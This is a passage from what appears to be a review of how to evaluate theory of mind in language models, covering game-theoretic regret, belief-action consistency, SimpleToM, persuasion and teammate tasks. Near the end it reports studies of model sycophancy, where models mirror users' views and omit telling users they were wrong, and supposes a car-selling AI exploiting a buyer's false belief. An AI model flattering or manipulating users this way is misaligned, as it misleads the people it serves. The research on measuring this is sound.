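The total regret of 0.444 can therefore be split in two ways. Policy accounts for 0.030 and belief for 0.414 if the evaluator corrects the policy first, but policy accounts for 0.238 and belief for 0.206 if the evaluator corrects the beliefs first. The splits differ because LLAMA-3 70B predicted only 72.4% of the moves, so following its predictions would have helped very little. The saving of 0.030 may even be zero, since the margin of error on the model's own play is 0.107. Neither split is more correct, so an evaluator should report all four numbers instead of one percentage for "failures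 of inference".

The design requires an opponent whose rule is known to the evaluator, such as a program. The model first plays normally, with no questions about its beliefs. For the best-response condition, the evaluator asks the model at each decision how likely each of the opponent's moves is, then plays the best response to those probabilities. For the true-beliefs condition, the evaluator puts the opponent's actual probabilities in the prompt and changes nothing else. The evaluator can calculate perfect play from the opponent's rule.

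When an opponent responds to the model's moves, the conditions soon produce different histories, which makes them harder to compare. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, therefore also test models on recorded histories, so that every condition faces the same decisions. Their game is a repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins if both players choose the same place, and otherwise the hider wins. The opponents are programs that form beliefs about the model by known rules, so the researchers know the correct answer for both the opponent's belief and its next move.

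When given the opponent's true beliefs, GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 52 of 54 decisions (96.3%), up from 36 (66.7%) without them. Random choice would pick the best action about half the time. The test covered only six matches, but it suggests that GPT-5.4 had more trouble working out the opponent's beliefs than using them.

"True beliefs" means something different in these two studies. LLAMA-3's prompt gave the opponent's next move, so the model only had to choose a reply. GPT-5.4 received the opponent's belief about GPT-5.4's own next move, and still had to work out what an opponent with that belief would do. An evaluator could run both versions to locate an error.

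A model that has true beliefs and plays well may not be using those beliefs to choose its moves. When Riemer and colleagues also told LLAMA-3 70B to maximise its points, its regret fell from 0.238 to 0.153. When they then removed the history of earlier rounds from this prompt, regret rose to 1.275, which is worse than random play, even though the prompt still contained the opponent's next move and the payoffs, which are all a player needs to win. When they removed the payoffs instead of the history, regret fell to 0.103. The model was probably relying more on which moves had won before than on working out a reply to the move it had been told about.

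The best response to an opponent's next move is also not always the best policy over a whole game. A player who always defects against tit-for-tat best-responds to a correct prediction in every round after the first. A round-by-round comparison would show no failure to act on those predictions, although cooperating would have earned nearly three times as much. When the opponent reacts to the player's moves, the evaluator has to ask how the opponent would answer each possible move, and the hypothetical player has to plan ahead.

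### The same test on people

Nash equilibrium assumes that players best-respond to their beliefs and that those beliefs are correct (Friedman, 2019). If players depart from equilibrium, their moves alone don't show which assumption failed, so economists have long compared people's actions with their stated beliefs.

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008), people played 14 two-person games with three moves each and stated how likely their opponent was to make each move. In almost half of the games, on average, they did not choose the move with the highest expected payoff given their stated beliefs. Those beliefs also showed deeper strategic thinking than their actions did. People seemed to consider the opponent's incentives more when predicting the opponent's move than when choosing their own.

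Other experiments found higher rates. In *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009), people played ten games with three moves, and 67.2% of their actions were best responses to their stated beliefs. *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?* (Wolff and Folli, 2024) lists seven earlier studies whose main rates range from 52% to 89%.

These rates are hard to compare because random choice produces a best response half the time with two moves and a third of the time with three. A fairer measure puts random choice at 0% and perfect consistency at 100%. On this scale, the 52% rate from Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's three-move games becomes (52 − 33.3)/(100 − 33.3), or about 28%, and the 89% rate from two-move games becomes (89 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 78%. The gap between the studies is still large, so the number of moves does not fully explain it.

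People can therefore predict an opponent's move and fail to act on the prediction, much as LLAMA-2 did. But Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker's participants played each game once, whereas LLAMA-2 could see up to 99 rounds in which its opponent had made the same move.

### Which belief did the player act on?

Comparing belief with action assumes that the belief someone states is the one they acted on. Wolff and Folli doubt this. In their main experiment, 55 people made 24 choices among four boxes and won €7 if they picked a different box from the one chosen by a randomly selected participant in an earlier study. About 68% of the choices were best responses to stated beliefs. The researchers varied how many earlier choices people saw, from none to 360, and were surprised to find that more information didn't raise the best-response rate.

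Wolff and Folli suggest that an uncertain person draws a belief from a range of possible ones each time they need it and treats it as the truth, rather than keeping a single probability in mind. In a further experiment, the researchers asked people for the same belief again after seven seconds, with no new information, and people often gave a different answer.

A perfectly rational player can look inconsistent if it draws one belief to choose a box and another, independently, to answer the evaluator. Suppose there are two boxes, and each draw has a 70% chance of favouring the left one and a 30% chance of favouring the right. The two draws favour the same box with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The player's measured best-response rate would then be 58%, even though it always made the best response to the belief it drew when choosing.

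The problem is at least as serious for language models. Riemer and colleagues obtained each prediction from a separate prompt, after the model had already chosen its move, so the prediction may have played no part in the choice. The prompt format also made a large difference. They tested Mixtral with three formats, using each for both moves and predictions.

| Format | Correct predictions | Functional regret | Best-response regret | Difference |
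|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 | 0.492 |
| Answering a question | 59.6% | 0.881 | 0.606 | 0.275 |
| Reasoning before answering | 33.5% | 0.648 | 0.998 | −0.350 |

When asked to reason first, Mixtral predicted its opponent's moves no better than chance, even though the opponent made the same move every time. Mixtral played better than it would have by following those predictions, so the difference (the score from following them minus its actual score) is negative. The same is true of the DeepSeek model. A negative difference can't measure what a model lost by ignoring a good belief, and it suggests that something other than the stated prediction guided the moves. A positive difference may not measure that loss either, because the model may not have formed the prediction before it chose its move.

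An evaluator could ask for the prediction just before the move, but this may change the move. The effect seems small in people. *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games* reports that asking for beliefs mostly had no significant effect on later actions. But the effect can be large in language models. When Xie and colleagues asked models for a prediction and the best action before the move, GPT-5.4's payoff as the hider rose by 9 points per 50-round match, but Qwen2.5-32B scored 27 to 32 points lower against a win-stay, lose-shift opponent, though the prompts in the Qwen comparison also differed in other ways.

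Unlike a psychologist studying people, someone evaluating a language model can copy the conversation just before the decision and ask for the move in one copy and the prediction in the other. Asking for the prediction then doesn't affect the move. Asking for it in several copies would also show how much the prediction varies, which Wolff and Folli could only sample by asking people twice. These methods don't establish that the model uses the prediction when it moves. The condition with true beliefs offers better evidence of that, because the evaluator can change the belief in the prompt and see whether the move changes too.

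### When departing from the best response is reasonable

Regret counts only the focal agent's own points, so generous choices score as errors. In the prisoner's dilemma from the three-game example, a player who expects cooperation with probability 0.7 earns 2.1 points on average by cooperating and 3.8 by defecting. Cooperating therefore has an expected regret of 1.7, but it also raises the other player's expected payoff from 0.3 to 3.6. A player who values each of the other's points at more than about half of one of their own (1.7/3.3) would do better by cooperating, but the evaluator would record the choice as a failure to act on a belief.

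In constant-sum games, the total payoff is fixed, so players cannot give up points to raise it. According to Wolff and Folli's list, the best-response rate in Rey-Biel's experiment was 69% in constant-sum games and 65% in the others. A wish to raise the total therefore explains little of the inconsistency in his experiment, though people might still have disliked unequal results or avoided risk.

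An evaluator can tell a model to maximise its own points and see whether the gap closes. That instruction lowered LLAMA-3's regret in the condition with true beliefs by about a third, so an unclear goal may have caused part of that regret. An evaluator can also relabel the moves to see whether the labels affect the choice. Sobotka and colleagues found that their models favoured whichever move was labelled A, even when B was better by the models' own estimates, and a concern for fairness or risk can't explain that preference.

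Caution is harder to rule out as a reason for high functional regret. Some researchers think AI systems should aim for a guaranteed result against any opponent, as the Nash equilibrium provides in Rock, Paper, Scissors. Riemer and colleagues accept this for settings where all the players are well-designed AI systems, but argue that language models mostly deal with people and other imperfect partners, where planning for the worst case gives up points. They acknowledge that people may not want a system that exploits them. If a designer has deliberately limited such exploitation, high functional regret against a weak opponent could mean the limit works.

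### When the best policy is unknown

Outside simple games, an evaluator often can't work out what the best policy would have earned, and so can't calculate regret. Riemer and colleagues suggest using total reward instead. For a given task and partner, regret is a constant minus the reward, so both measures rank systems in the same order. But reward doesn't show how far the best system falls short of the best policy, and it can't be compared across tasks with different stakes.

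The payoff a model loses by not acting on its own predictions can still be calculated when the best possible payoff is unknown. It is the difference between two regrets, so the best payoff cancels out, leaving what the hypothetical player would have earned minus what the model earned. To work out what the hypothetical player would do, the evaluator still needs the payoffs and a way to calculate a best response.

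In a used-car sale, that calculation is easy only if the evaluator restricts the bargaining. Suppose the car is worth €6,000 to the buyer, who believes the seller would accept €4,000 with probability 0.7 and €5,000 with certainty. If the buyer can make only one offer, offering €4,000 is worth 0.7 × €2,000 = €1,400 on average and offering €5,000 is worth €1,000, so the best response is to offer €4,000. If the buyer can try again after a refusal, the value of the first offer also depends on how the seller would respond to it and to every later offer. The estimate of 0.7 is then not enough to determine a best response, so the evaluator has to elicit beliefs about the seller's whole strategy or compare the system with a strong human or artificial negotiator.

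## Do language models act on the mental states they infer?

In Rock, Paper, Scissors, several language models from 2023 predicted an opponent's repeated move almost perfectly but did not use the prediction when choosing their own moves. It is harder to tell whether newer models also fail to act on the beliefs and desires they infer, because in most tests a model only answers questions about somebody else's behaviour and never has to act.

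### Predicting and judging what others do

SimpleToM, Gu and colleagues' test, contains 1,147 two-sentence stories. In the one about the mouldy crisps, Mary picks up a closed can and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention that she can't see inside, so a model has to infer this from its general knowledge of crisp cans. Other stories involve second-hand goods with hidden faults, locked phones and mislabelled containers. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and Gu and colleagues kept only those that three human annotators all accepted on every point.

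Each story comes with one question about awareness (does Mary know about the mould?), one about behaviour (will she pay or report it?) and one about judgment (given that she paid, was that reasonable?). Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Released | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
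| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 98.6 | 58.8 | 32.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | February 2025 | 97.0 | 67.8 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |

All three questions are about the same story, so the scores give a minimum for how often a model's answers were inconsistent. GPT-5 was right about awareness in 98.5% of stories and about behaviour in 64.4%. In at least 34.1% of stories, or about 390, it correctly answered that a character didn't know something but predicted that the character would act as if they did. Newer models weren't consistently better on the behaviour question. On that question, o1-preview scored about 20 points higher than GPT-5 and about 25 points higher than the later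 version of o1.

GPT-4o scored 15.3% on judgment, far below chance, so its errors were systematic. It usually called purchases like Mary's unreasonable, which would make sense if she had known about the mould. This resembles the curse of knowledge in people. In another story, Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. When Gu and colleagues told GPT-4o to think step by step, it reasoned that the toolbox held a dangerous snake, so the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It never considered whether the neighbour could know about the snake.

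People who answered the questions for 50 of the stories did well on all three kinds. The models' low scores therefore can't be explained only by the stories' openings, which may lead any reader to expect the mould or the snake to matter. Gu and colleagues also reworded the judgment question for three models, and none scored above 30% on any version.

The awareness scores are weaker evidence of social reasoning than they seem, because the main character is unaware in every story. A program that always answered "no" would score 100% on awareness, and one that always answered "reasonable" would score 100% on judgment. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on awareness, while a version three times its size scored 62.1%. The smaller model's higher score is more likely to come from a tendency to answer "no" than from better social reasoning. Larger models may also favour particular answers, and part of the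 gap between their awareness and judgment scores could come from favouring "no" on the first question and "not reasonable" on the second. Adding versions of the stories in which Mary opens the can and looks inside would reveal these tendencies, as BigToM does by having Noor see the swap in half of its stories.

### Missing capacity or unused competence?

A model may fail the behaviour question because it can't work out what follows from Mary's ignorance, which Saxena and colleagues call capacity limitation, or because it doesn't take her ignorance into account unless asked, which they call latent competence. The remedies would differ, since better prompts can help only if the model already has the ability.

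To test them, Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's answer to it in the prompt, then asked about behaviour or judgment. This reminder adds no outside information about whether Mary knows, although it suggests that her knowledge matters. It raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o's rose from 49.5% to 82.8% on behaviour, but only from 15.3% to 42.2% on judgment.

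Asking models to think step by step helped much less and left GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B all below 40% on judgment. When Gu and colleagues added an instruction to think about what each person was or wasn't aware of, the three models scored between 77.8% and 86.7%. With both this instruction and the reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 97.1% across the three questions.

These models could evidently infer a character's behaviour from her ignorance, but often didn't begin that inference without a prompt. Gurney's causal model concerns this first step. However, the instruction also reveals the point of the test, so a model that learned from it only to choose whatever an ignorant person would do would answer every question correctly.

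Saxena and colleagues ran similar tests on three smaller models, with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They compared the reminder with an example behaviour question and its correct answer, taken from the same family of stories, such as those about food in shops. They also tried training the models briefly on such an example, then undid the training before the next question. These are the percentages for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from 2024.

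| Help given | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4 | 28.9 | 26.2 |
| Reminder | 99.2 | 63.2 | 34.0 |
| Answered example | 99.4 | 66.0 | 14.0 |
| Reminder and brief training | 99.8 | 69.7 | 33.7 |

The answered example improved behaviour prediction slightly more than the reminder did, but it made judgment worse. If it had taught Llama to take people's ignorance into account, judgment should have improved as well. Llama may have learned only how to answer behaviour questions, since it never saw an answered judgment question. The judgment score of GPT-oss-20B, released in August 2025, rose from 3.1% to 26.8% with an example from the same family of stories, and to 42.2% with one from a different family. If examples helped by teaching the model about the situation, the one from the same family should have helped at least as much.

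The reminder is therefore the better test of unused competence, and its effect seems to depend on model size. On behaviour questions, it removed about 91% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors and 66% of GPT-4o's. Within the Llama-3.1 family, it removed 75% of the 405B model's errors and 35% of the 8B model's under Gu and colleagues' scoring. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, it removed 48% of Llama-3.1-8B's errors, 23% of Qwen-2.5-7B's and 17% of GPT-oss-20B's. Unused competence thus explains most of the larger models' mistakes about behaviour, while the small models probably also lack some of the reasoning. The results on judgment questions fit this pattern less well, because Llama-3.1-405B scored only 25.8% on them even with the reminder.

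The sizes of these gaps also depend on how researchers determine a model's answer. On the same stories, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 23.4% on judgment in Gu and colleagues' test and 74.0% in Saxena and colleagues', while Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.6% in the first and 26.2% in the second. Gu and colleagues had the models choose an answer, whereas Saxena and colleagues calculated which answer's full text the model found more probable. This difference in method probably explains much of the discrepancy, which reverses the ranking of the two models.

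The gap is also much smaller on other tests than on SimpleToM, where the three small models scored 21 to 72 points lower on the applied questions than on the awareness questions. On OpenToM, which has longer stories about several characters, the difference ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero. On DynToM, which follows characters through five scenes, Qwen scored 7.3 points higher when it had to work out how mental states were related or had changed than when it had to identify one. The questions in OpenToM and DynToM are not as closely matched as those in SimpleToM, so the differences partly reflect how hard each type of question is.

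DynToM provides some evidence of missing capacity. Saxena and colleagues gave the models a table with the correct belief, emotion, intention and action for each scene. Llama's overall score rose only from 19.7% to 22.0%, and Qwen's from 35.7% to 42.2%, while guessing would score about 14%. Even with this table, Llama usually failed to identify how the mental states changed. But its score rose to 32.6% when it was given answered questions about the same characters, so the form of the task caused at least some of its errors. Saxena and colleagues don't decide between their two explanations, and their results provide little evidence about models much larger than 20 billion parameters.

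### Persuading someone whose mind is hidden

SimpleToM tests only a model's predictions and judgments about other people. To find out whether a model acts on what it infers, an evaluator has to measure the inference and the action on the same items. Otherwise, the situations in which the model acts may be harder to understand than the ones it answers questions about.

Moore, Overmark and colleagues (2025) introduced a persuasion task in which the model is a participant. People did better than o1-preview when they had to find out what the other player knew and wanted, but o1-preview did better than people when it was told. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) extended the task in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* and tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025.

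The persuader has to get another player, the target, to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of language models, the speed of their development and public trust in them. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the target starts out knowing only five. In this invented example, the target values safety and speed equally and doesn't care about trust, and the persuader wants proposal A.

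| Proposal | Effects the target knows | Effects only the persuader knows | Full value to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None that matter | Safety +1 | 1 |
| B | None that matter | Safety +1, speed +1 | 2 |
| C | Speed +1 | Safety −1 | 0 |

At first the target prefers C. If the persuader reveals everything, the target will choose B. The persuader wins by revealing only how A and C affect safety. The target then values A at 1 and C at 0, and B appears to be worth nothing. This works only because the target values safety. For a target who wanted less safety, the same two facts would lower A's value and raise C's. Moore and colleagues generated 100 games with this structure, in which the persuader must disclose some facts and withhold others.

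In one condition of the games, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the other, it had to find out through conversation. The target in the first experiment was a program that changed its choice only when new facts made another proposal better by its own values. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, so the persuader could learn little without asking.

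o3 excelled when the target's mental states were visible but did no better than chance when they were hidden. Human persuaders did moderately well in both conditions. o3's failure differs from the Rock player's because the Rock player already had the right prediction. It is closer to that of Mahadew and Shock's agents, which did badly once the researchers removed the agents' drive to seek information. In the hidden condition, the policy fails first because o3 doesn't ask the right questions or doesn't use the answers, so it lacks the information it needs to infer well.

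Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 shows no evidence of planning theory of mind. They suggest that it associates mental states with typical behaviour, whereas people understand mental states as causes they can change. The result with hidden mental states fits this explanation, but it would also fit a model that could reason about causes but didn't usually ask first what the target knows and values. Instructing o3 to ask this first would help separate the two explanations. The comparison shows that o3 could choose the right disclosures when it had the facts about the target, so its difficulty was either in getting those facts or in combining that step with choosing what to disclose.

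o3 persuaded human targets better than human persuaders did, which it had not done with the programmed target. Moore and colleagues found this both when people played the target's role with assigned values and when the experiment measured whether people's own views shifted. In both experiments, the difference was statistically significant when the targets' mental states were visible. Unlike the program, people respond to rhetoric and tend to cooperate, so o3's success with them doesn't establish that it modelled them well.

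### Arranging what others see

People can also change someone's beliefs without talking to them. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) reversed the Sally-Anne task, so that the model has to cause Sally's false belief. Their test, NCP-ExploreToM, gives a model a set of goals for what characters should believe. The model can send characters into and out of rooms, move objects, and change an object's properties, such as the temperature of a hotel minibar. The characters act only when the model directs them, and they believe what they have observed.

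Suppose the goal is for Liam to believe that Ava is in the break room while she is in the lobby. The model can send both of them to the break room, take Liam out, and then move Ava to the lobby. If it moves Ava first, Liam never sees her in the break room. Harder goals concern beliefs about beliefs, such as getting Liam to think that Ava thinks a clock is in the cupboard. Slater and colleagues also combined up to three goals in one task, so a move that achieves one goal can undo another.

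The study used 600 tasks, made by placing each of 120 sets of goals in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. The six models tested ranged from Claude 3 Haiku (2024) to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (both 2025). Forty people recruited online did 15 tasks each, so every task had one human attempt. GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks and was the only model to outperform the human participants. People's results varied less between settings than any model's did.

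This comparison with people is rough. The human participants used a click-and-drag display instead of text. Slater and colleagues also admitted only those who had passed two basic tasks, so the baseline represents people who could already do simple versions of the task.

All the models, and the people, did better at producing true beliefs than false ones. The model only has to let Liam see where Ava is to give him a true belief about her, but it must also keep him from seeing the change to give him a false one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on a false-belief task were about a sixth of its odds on a true-belief task.

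Slater and colleagues also measured inference on matching items. For each task, they generated a story in which the goals were achieved and asked the model a question about each part of the result, such as where Liam thinks Ava is and where she really is. The model passed if it answered every question correctly. On false-belief tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about an eighth as high when it had to act as when it answered questions. For example, at that ratio, a model that passed 90% of the question versions (odds of 9 to 1) would pass about 53% of the action versions.

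GPT-5 did about equally well in both formats on false-belief tasks, and Slater and colleagues could not confirm a difference between them. This doesn't show that GPT-5 acts on whatever it can infer, because it may have passed different tasks in each format. If it passed 78% of the tasks in each format, for example, the share it passed in both could be anywhere from 56% to 78%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's larger gap doesn't necessarily mean that it ignored its inferences either. It answered questions about a finished story, but when it acted, it had to invent the story while pursuing several goals at once, which would be demanding even if the goals were only about objects. The test also requires less social inference than persuading a target with hidden values, because the model doesn't have to discover anyone's desires and can work out every belief from what each character saw. GPT-5's 80% is therefore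 compatible with o3's failure when the target's mind was hidden, even ignoring the difference between the models.

### Telling a teammate what they don't know

*Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test* (Ackerman, 2026) makes the most direct comparison of inference and action, using a text-based game. A model plays as A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. The players watch objects move between a bag, a box and a basket, but miss any moves made while they are outside the room. At the end, the model learns which player will have to name the contents of one container. It can tell someone what is in a container, ask someone, or pass. Telling or asking deducts half a point, passing deducts nothing, and a correct answer gives the answerer's team one point.

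Suppose B sees a ball go into the box and leaves, and C then replaces the ball with a banana while the model's player watches. If B has to say what is in the box, the model should tell B about the banana. Telling B uses half a point but earns one when B answers correctly, whereas passing earns nothing because B will say "ball". If nothing changed after B left, telling B wastes half a point. In both cases the wrong choice between telling and passing loses half a point, so average regret is half a point times the share of wrong choices.

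Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024, the newest from the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series. Ten people, recruited through online groups interested in AI alignment, did well on all the main tasks. Ackerman uses their results only to show that the tasks are clear and doable.

In one set of tests, the models had to choose an action without writing out any reasoning. Models older than GPT-5 did no better overall than a player who always made the same choice. The most recent models matched people in judging when a teammate lacked knowledge. When they could reason first, the best models were nearly perfect on all the main tasks.

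Ackerman then asked two groups of models, again without reasoning, questions such as "Does B know for certain what the box currently contains?" instead of requesting an action. The scenarios stayed the same, so the results can be compared directly with those for action. In another version, Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew or believed and asked for an action. This is close to the condition with true beliefs in the Rock, Paper, Scissors experiment. The table gives average percentages of correct responses. The more capable group includes Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o, and the weakest group includes GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

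| Models | Whose knowledge | Reports it correctly | Acts correctly | Acts correctly given the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More capable | Teammate's | 95.0 | 89.3 | 98.1 |
| More capable | Its own | 61.5 | 53.2 | 91.9 |
| Weakest | Teammate's | 86.4 | 44.0 | 51.7 |
| Weakest | Its own | 73.8 | 39.3 | 48.9 |

The weakest models could usually say whether B knew what was in the container, but they acted correctly in only 44.0% of cases, below the 50% they would have scored by always telling or always passing. Giving them the list raised their average only to 51.7%, so most of their difficulty was in choosing an action. The effect varied widely between models. Kimi K2 rose from 55.0% to 85.0%, while Qwen3-Next-80B fell from 38.3% to 3.3%, apparently because it misread the list as an answer key.

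Among the more capable models, the gap between reporting a teammate's knowledge and acting on it is only about six points, and the margins of error overlap. These models had more trouble when the teammate had left the room with a belief that might be true or false. They acted correctly in 64.3% of these cases, compared with 97.4% with the list. They tended to tell B the contents even when B was already right. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 told B that the bag held an orange, although B had watched C put it there.

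This result may not be another dissociation. The same models could identify B's belief 99.7% of the time, but Ackerman asked about it only in scenarios where it was false, and the models made many of their mistakes in scenarios where it was true. A model that treated B as always mistaken could do well on the question and still speak up too often. Asking the question in both kinds of scenario would settle whether the models inferred that B was right. They may have done so and told B anyway, perhaps because of a tendency to be informative.

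Further tests suggest that the capable models keep track of beliefs in this game. Adding irrelevant events to the story barely affected their accuracy, but adding events that changed what the players knew or believed lowered it. When models used reasoning, they often restated who had seen what before choosing, which in effect gave them Ackerman's list. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in the scenario with the orange and correctly chose to pass.

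Reasoning did not help GPT-5 as much on SimpleToM, where it still missed more than a third of the behaviour questions. One likely reason is that the story about Mary gives no cue to consider what she knows, whereas the rules in Ackerman's prompt state that players outside the room don't know what happens inside.

The models' judgments of their own knowledge are harder to interpret. In one scenario, the player sees C put an apple in the box, then leaves while the others stay, and will later have to say what is in the box. Ackerman counts asking the teammate as the correct action, because someone may have moved the apple. Asking guarantees a correct answer but loses half a point, for a net score of 0.5. The expected score for passing equals the probability that the apple is still there. A player who puts that probability at 0.7 should therefore pass, even if it understands that it doesn't know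 for certain. GPT-5 without reasoning did pass, and Ackerman scores this as a failure to recognise its own ignorance.

The direct question avoids this problem because it asks whether the player knows "for certain", and no payoff depends on the answer. The more capable models were right only 61.5% of the time about themselves, compared with 95.0% about their teammate. Without reasoning, they seem to have trouble recognising their own ignorance, which is a failure of inference as well as of action.

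## What does an evaluator miss by scoring only one outcome?

An evaluator who scores only inference or only behaviour may approve the wrong system or try to fix the wrong part of a system, because a system can infer correctly and still behave badly, or behave well without inferring anything about anyone. Scoring both takes a lot of work, since the evaluator needs the right answer about another person's mind as well as the value of each action the system could take.

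### Good behaviour without inference

Gurney's main example of social behaviour without theory of mind comes from the economist John Miller, who evolves very simple machines on a computer. *Ex Machina* (Miller, 2022) uses this method to study conflict, coordination, cooperation, commerce and communication. *Communication and Coordination* (Miller and Moser, 2003) shows in detail how such machines learn to coordinate in a stag hunt. Two stag hunters get 20 points each, and two hare hunters get 12 each. If only one player hunts stag, that player gets 10 and the other gets 18.5.

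Each player is a finite-state machine, so it is always in one of a small number of states. In each state it either sends a token or chooses a move, and the token it receives determines which state it enters next. The tokens have no meaning at the start. One machine in the paper has three states and begins by sending token 1. If it receives a 1 in return, it hunts stag. Otherwise it hunts hare.

Thirty machines play one another once per generation. To fill the next generation, the program repeatedly picks two machines at random and copies the one with more points, then makes a random change to about half the copies. Miller and Moser ran this for a million generations. Without tokens, stag hunting never became the usual outcome. With three states and one token, most games ended with both players hunting stag in 67.1% of generations. With four states and four tokens, the figure was 99.4%.

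An evaluator who scored only behaviour would give the four-state machines a near-perfect score for coordination. But the three-state machine's policy fits in two sentences, and it includes no estimate of what the other player believes or wants. Evolution fitted the machines to one another, because those that responded badly left fewer copies. If a partner sent token 1 and then hunted hare, the three-state machine would hunt stag alone and get 10 points instead of 12. It would repeat the mistake in the next game, because it starts every game in the same state and keeps no record of earlier games.

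Gurney argues that we must either accept that social behaviour is possible without theory of mind or credit these machines with higher-order cognition. The first option is much more plausible. Players may still need information about each other, since Miller and Moser's two-state machines, which couldn't use the tokens properly, never settled on hunting stag.

People's behaviour can mislead an evaluator too. In the dot perspective task, people respond faster when a figure on the screen sees the same dots they do. In *Avatars and Arrows*, Santiesteban, Catmur and colleagues replaced the figure with an arrow in some trials and found an effect of similar size, which probably comes from drawing attention to one side of the picture.

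The psychologist Cecilia Heyes uses the term "submentalizing" for general mechanisms, such as shifts of attention, that can produce the same behaviour as reasoning about minds. She suggests that they are a fast and efficient alternative to such reasoning in many everyday situations.

Psychologists still disagree about the dot task. According to *Age of avatar modulates the altercentric bias in a visual perspective-taking task*, some studies found a weaker effect when researchers replaced the figure with an object or blocked its view, while others found no difference. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes an experiment in which the effect was no longer significant when researchers stopped mentioning the participants' own perspective in the instructions, which suggests that a reflexive shift of attention is not enough to produce it. In a brain-imaging study of 82 adults,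 *Patterns of multiple brain network activation in dot perspective task*, the figure activated parts of the brain network associated with mentalizing and the arrow did not, but that activity may not be what slowed the responses. Response times alone can't settle the disagreement, so researchers have also changed the cue, blocked the figure's view and recorded brain activity.

A task may also reward skills other than the one the evaluator wants to test. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a programme called Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) to build AI coaches for search-and-rescue teams that were meant to use abilities like theory of mind. According to Gurney, the coaches made valuable contributions, but participants could do very well without much social interaction, so the coaches' theory of mind was largely redundant. A high team score was therefore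 weak evidence that a coach understood the participants.

Evaluators could check for this by switching off or scrambling the coach's model of the team and running the same task again. If the team does equally well, its score doesn't measure that model. Gurney recommends designing tasks that people can't complete well without mentalizing, because the team members know different things and the situation is complex. This resembles Riemer and colleagues' proposal to ask how much a player would lose by treating one opponent like another.

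An evaluator who scores only whether a coach helps a rescue team find more people may miss that the coach is following a simple rule. The team may reasonably not care how the coach works as long as it helps. But if the team or the task changes and the rule stops working, the coach may have no other way to choose its advice.

### Accurate inference, bad behaviour

An accuracy score doesn't measure what a system does with its inferences. Suppose an AI system selling a used car correctly infers that the buyer thinks the car comes with a guarantee, which it doesn't. The system could correct the buyer, reinforce the false belief, or say nothing and charge more. It would get the same accuracy score in all three cases.

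Flattery has been the easiest of these uses to study. Researchers call it sycophancy when a language model agrees with users or praises them more than it should. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured both what models inferred about users and how the models then answered those users. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used a chatbot for their ordinary questions, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave these conversations to Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini and asked each model to describe the student's political views. The students judged Claude's descriptions broadly accurate in 45% of cases and GPT's in 71%.

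Jain and colleagues also asked the models to explain one policy the US government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration and taxes. The models answered once with a student's conversations and once without them. The students rated how similar each answer was to their own views, from 1 to 4. Access to the conversations made no significant difference on its own, but answers were closer to a student's views when the model had inferred those views accurately. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 for GPT when the model inferred the student's views very accurately than when it inferred nothing.

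An evaluator who scored only the descriptions would count greater accuracy as an improvement, even though it came with more mirroring. Some of this association may be an artefact, because the same students rated the descriptions and the answers, and the analysis doesn't adjust for students who rate everything highly. Mirroring also isn't always a fault, because a student may want a policy they can support. Jain and colleagues accept that deciding when it becomes excessive is a value judgement.

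In a second test, flattery did not depend on understanding the user. Jain and colleagues took ten personal conflicts from an online forum where readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. They rewrote each as a request for advice and checked whether models suggested that the user had done anything wrong. Without any earlier conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted any such suggestion in 30% of its answers and GPT 4.1 Mini in 73%. Giving the models a summary of what they had learned about the user was associated with a rise in this omission rate of 45 percentage points for Gemini and 33 for Claude. GPT 5.1, the newest model tested, showed no significant change.

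How often Claude and GPT 4.1 Mini sided with a student was not significantly related to how well they had understood the student's personality. Some models became more agreeable after unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user, with a rise of 15 points for Llama 4 Scout. So a model can flatter people without knowing much about them, and an evaluator can't use its accuracy to predict how often it will flatter them.

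### When is agreement a fault?

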